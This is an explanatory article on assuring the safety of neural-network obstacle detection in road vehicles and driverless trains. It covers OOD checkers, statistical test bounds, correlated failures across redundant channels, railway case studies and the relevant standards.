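Safety engineers often divide a task between a "doer", which performs it, and a "checker", which can block an unsafe result. The doer may be a large neural network that nobody can fully verify. If the checker reliably blocks the doer's dangerous mistakes, the safety case can rely mainly on the checker.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, point out that an OOD detector acts as a checker and therefore needs even more rigorous evidence than the model it checks. A traditional checker is simple enough to verify, but many OOD detectors are learned. PROWL, for instance, relies on two large neural networks, DINOv2 and CutLER.

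Cheng and colleagues express their main requirements as relations between sets. Let A be the inputs that the detector accepts as familiar, D the inputs inside the operational design domain, and C the inputs on which the checked network is certain. The detector should satisfy

A ⊆ D and A ⊆ C

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The network's error rate on accepted inputs must also stay below a chosen limit.

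The condition A ⊆ D isn't enough. A pallet on an ordinary street in daylight lies inside the operational design domain, so the detector could accept the scene without violating this condition. The condition A ⊆ C helps only if the developer can tell when the network is certain, and the network's own confidence doesn't reliably indicate this. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether a prediction is correct and whether it stays the same after small random changes to the image. A network that labels the pallet "road" fails this test, but only a test image with a labelled pallet can reveal the failure.

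Some operating conditions can't be checked from images. If a company limits its cars to Munich, an OOD detector is unlikely to distinguish a street in Munich from one in another German city. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend defining the domain by visible properties such as weather. A satellite receiver would be better for checking whether a car is within the city limits.

A checker that examines only the doer's detections cannot find an object that the doer missed. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a checker that confirms the signs a neural network has recognised. For unrecognised signs, the project has to rely on other measures, such as a thorough description of the environment and systematic test cases.

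Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, tested such a checker in simulated train journeys through a shunting yard. A neural network looked for signals in real photographs, and the checker used conventional image processing to confirm each detection. In some tests, a second safeguard used a map of the signals. It ignored detections in unexpected places and stopped the train if an expected signal was missing. Each row shows the results of 500 journeys:

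| Arrangement | Journeys without a dangerous situation | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 100% | 500 | None |
| Network and checker | 63.2% | 0 | 2,335 |
| Network and map | 82.8% | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Network, map and checker | 63.0% | 0 | 2,094 |

The network alone was perfectly safe only because a false stop signal halted the train near the start of every journey. A safety case therefore also needs a requirement for useful operation.

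The checker removed all false detections, but adding it to the map reduced the share of safe journeys by almost 20 percentage points. Gruteser and colleagues traced the problem to signals that allowed the train to proceed and then changed back to stop. The checker sometimes rejected a correct detection of the stop signal. By then the map safeguard no longer applied, so the train could run past the signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of journeys were safe.

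### How many obstacles a test needs

Cheng and colleagues propose statistical tests as evidence for a checker. The simplest one counts encounters with unknown obstacles. If a detector misses a share p of them, its probability of finding all obstacles in n independent encounters is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at the 95% level makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

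p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3%. This means that a detector with a miss rate of 3% would have only about a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the tested detector misses 3% of obstacles.

To support a claim that a detector misses at most one obstacle in 10,000 encounters, a developer needs about 30,000 test encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of test encounters, and the developer needs about 47,000.

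These encounters are hard to gather in traffic. If a car meets an unknown obstacle once every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 30,000 encounters takes 300 million kilometres of driving. Staging obstacles on a test track is faster, but the bound then applies only to obstacles and conditions like the staged ones.

The encounters must also be independent. RoadObstacle21 contains 388 obstacles of only 31 kinds. A detector that found them all would have a miss rate of at most 0.8% if the encounters were independent. But if a detector either finds every example of a kind or misses them all, the test amounts to 31 trials, and the bound rises to 9%. A test that uses only daylight images can't bound the miss rate at night, however many images it includes.

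The developer also has to freeze the network and its threshold before the test begins, because a later change to either can invalidate the bound.

### From false alarms to unnecessary stops

At ten images per second, a car processes 36,000 images an hour, so SMIRK's limit of one false detection per 1,000 images allows 36 false detections an hour. SMIRK wouldn't brake for all of them, because it examines images only when radar indicates an imminent collision. At the same error rate, an obstacle detector that examined every image and triggered braking at every detection would stop the car unnecessarily every 100 seconds on average.

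A developer might therefore require flags in five consecutive images before braking. If false alarms in successive images were independent, five in a row would have probability 0.001^5, and the car would stop unnecessarily about once every three million years.

In reality, successive images are nearly identical. At 70 km/h, the car moves only 1.9 metres between images, so a shadow 40 metres ahead stays in view for about 20 of them. A shadow that causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause another in the next. If false alarms occur in runs of 20, the 36 per hour form about two runs, each long enough to stop the car. Requiring five flags in a row before braking would not prevent these stops.

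Borg and colleagues accounted for this similarity by keeping all images from each video sequence in the same set, either training or validation. Otherwise, the validation images would have been almost identical to the training images.

Miss rates have the same problem. A miss rate of 7% per image could mean that the detector misses every pedestrian in a few images, which is fairly harmless, or that it misses 7% of pedestrians in every image. SMIRK distinguishes these cases with a separate requirement that, in 99% of five-image sequences, it miss a pedestrian in at most one image. A detector that missed 7% of pedestrians throughout would fail, because only 93% of its sequences would meet that limit.

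SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that its OOD detector has flagged once, so the error rate per image isn't enough to determine how many pedestrians it would wrongly reject. Suppose the detector wrongly flags pedestrians in 1% of images and examines each pedestrian in 20 images. SMIRK would reject 18% of pedestrians at some point if the errors were independent, but only 1% if all 20 images of a pedestrian always gave the same result.

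Counting unnecessary stops per hour of driving avoids much of this uncertainty. The rule of 3/n also applies here, so 3,000 representative hours without an unnecessary stop support a claim of at most one such stop per 1,000 hours.

### Two channels that miss the same obstacle

Redundancy seems to reduce the huge number of test encounters needed. Suppose a vehicle has two detection channels, each of which misses 5% of obstacles, and brakes if either flags one. If their misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle in only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of encounters. Showing that each channel has a miss rate of 5% takes far fewer encounters than showing directly that the combined system has a miss rate of 0.25%.

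If the misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ p (1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each channel and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.3, this gives 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or 1.7%. The second channel then reduces the miss rate by a factor of three instead of 20. Improving both channels doesn't restore the larger factor. If each missed only 1% of obstacles at the same correlation, they would miss 0.31% together, which is still only about a threefold improvement.

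Correlated misses are likely when both channels use cameras, because a grey box on grey ballast is difficult for any camera. Shared software also makes them more likely. PROWL and PixOOD calculate different scores, but both use DINOv2 features, so both could miss an obstacle with road-like features. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish detectors built into the perception model from those that run separately. A built-in detector is more efficient, but its performance depends closely on the model it is supposed to monitor.

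The error rates also depend on how the channels are combined. If two channels each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, and their errors are independent, braking when either flags an obstacle gives a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Braking only when both do reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but raises the miss rate to 9.75%.

### Six channels on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) applied redundancy to driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They adopted a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in ten million hours of operation, reasoning that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

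The basic module has two camera channels. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, and it reports a fault if the channels keep disagreeing.

From published results, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that neither kind of channel could yet achieve a miss rate below 2%. They assumed 4% for each. They also assumed that the train encounters an obstacle or seriously degraded images twice a day. With independent misses, the dangerous failure rate of one module is

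(2/24) × 0.04² = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this step, which doesn't follow from its own figures, but even this lower value is 600 times the tolerable rate. The researchers therefore combined three modules and had the train brake unless all three reported a clear track. A dangerous failure now requires all six channels to miss:

(2/24) × (0.04²)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate, even though each channel on its own misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could be enough and that radar or lidar could reduce the rate further.

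The result depends almost entirely on the misses being independent. If the misses of the two channels in each module had a correlation of 0.3, each module would miss 1.3% of obstacles. Even if the three modules were still independent, the failure rate would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly twice the tolerable rate.

At two encounters a day, the tolerable rate allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle once in about 830,000 encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take 2.5 million encounters without such a shared miss. One train would need about 3,400 years to collect them, and a fleet of 1,000 trains would need more than three years. Redundancy therefore reduces the amount of testing only if the developer has another way to show that the channels fail independently.

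Gleirscher and colleagues propose such a test. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's result, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. But two channels could rely on different pixels and still both miss an obstacle in the dark. Comparing their actual misses would be more direct, but it would need many images. If each channel missed 4% of obstacles and the misses were independent, the developer would expect fewer than two shared misses in 1,000 obstacles.

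The researchers treat bad weather as a shared cause of failure that the cameras can detect. In thick fog, for example, the cameras produce successive images without recognisable shapes, and the train then makes an emergency stop. This argument doesn't cover lighter fog that hides a distant obstacle but leaves the rails visible.

They also propose a test for kinds of obstacle that the neural network has never learned to recognise. It uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon at least once. With 20 equally common types, the average is 72 draws. In the test, each type of coupon is a group of images that the network treats as obstacles for similar reasons. The developer draws obstacle images until every known group has appeared, then continues long enough that an overlooked group would probably have appeared too.

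The number of additional draws needed depends on how rare the overlooked kind of obstacle is. If it accounts for one obstacle in 1,000, about 3,000 random draws give a 95% chance of including at least one example. The images must also come from a collection that represents real encounters. If the collection has no images of wheelbarrows on the track, drawing more images from it can't show that the network misses them.

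The assessment covers misses but not unnecessary stops. Since any of the six channels can stop the train, their false alarms add up. If each channel caused one unnecessary stop per 100 hours, independently of the others, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### The safe.trAIn regional train

The German project safe.trAIn is developing a safety argument for AI-based obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023). In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) show how part of such an argument could work. They start with a list of known weaknesses of AI systems, such as inaccurate labels or poor performance in bad weather. For each weakness, they set specific goals and write requirements that the system either meets or fails.

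Their example is the component that finds the track in a camera image. For each difficult condition i, such as rain, dust on the lens or poor light, the developer collects a set of images D_i and requires

mean IoU on D_i ≥ v_i

where v_i is the minimum for that condition. Suppose the minimum is 80% everywhere, and the component scores 90% in clear weather, 85% in rain and 70% in fog. The developer must then improve its performance in fog or exclude fog from the operational design domain. A single average of 82% would have hidden the problem.

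Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that no list of conditions is certain to be complete, so they also require a search for unknown conditions that reduce performance, followed by a test on the examples it finds. However, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

They also require a network's performance and internal activity to be similar on real and synthetic images. PROWL's railway test with inpainted obstacles would need this kind of evidence before a developer could use it in a safety case.

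The case study illustrates the method but does not complete a safety case. It covers only the track-finding component, not the detection of unknown obstacles. It also does not set the minimum values, which a team of safety, AI and railway experts has to choose for each use.

### What standards and law require

For road vehicles, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a camera system missing a pallet because it never learned to recognise pallets. According to Borg and colleagues' 2022 summary of the draft, developers must test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They then estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter a dangerous scenario they have not found, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

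The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next encounter will involve a new kind of obstacle. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 encounters and 40 kinds of obstacle have appeared only once, the probability is about 4%. The encounters must be a random sample from normal service, and the estimate does not show whether the detector would find the new obstacles.

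Borg and colleagues also say that safety cases would have to satisfy ISO 8800, then a future standard on AI in road vehicles. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the proposed European AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of robustness. That wording sets no maximum miss rate, so a developer still has to choose and justify one.

According to Gleirscher and colleagues in 2023, the European railway safety standards in the EN 5012x series did not cover machine learning or driverless operation on open lines. One of them, EN 50129, accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against mistakes a neural network has learned. The researchers therefore recommend ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows a safety case to include such mistakes but sets no numerical safety targets.

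*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, recommends that developers adopt another practice from the car industry and define the operational design domain precisely enough for the system to detect when it has left that domain. This would help the system detect a snowstorm on a line approved only for clear weather, but not a pallet on the same line on a clear day.
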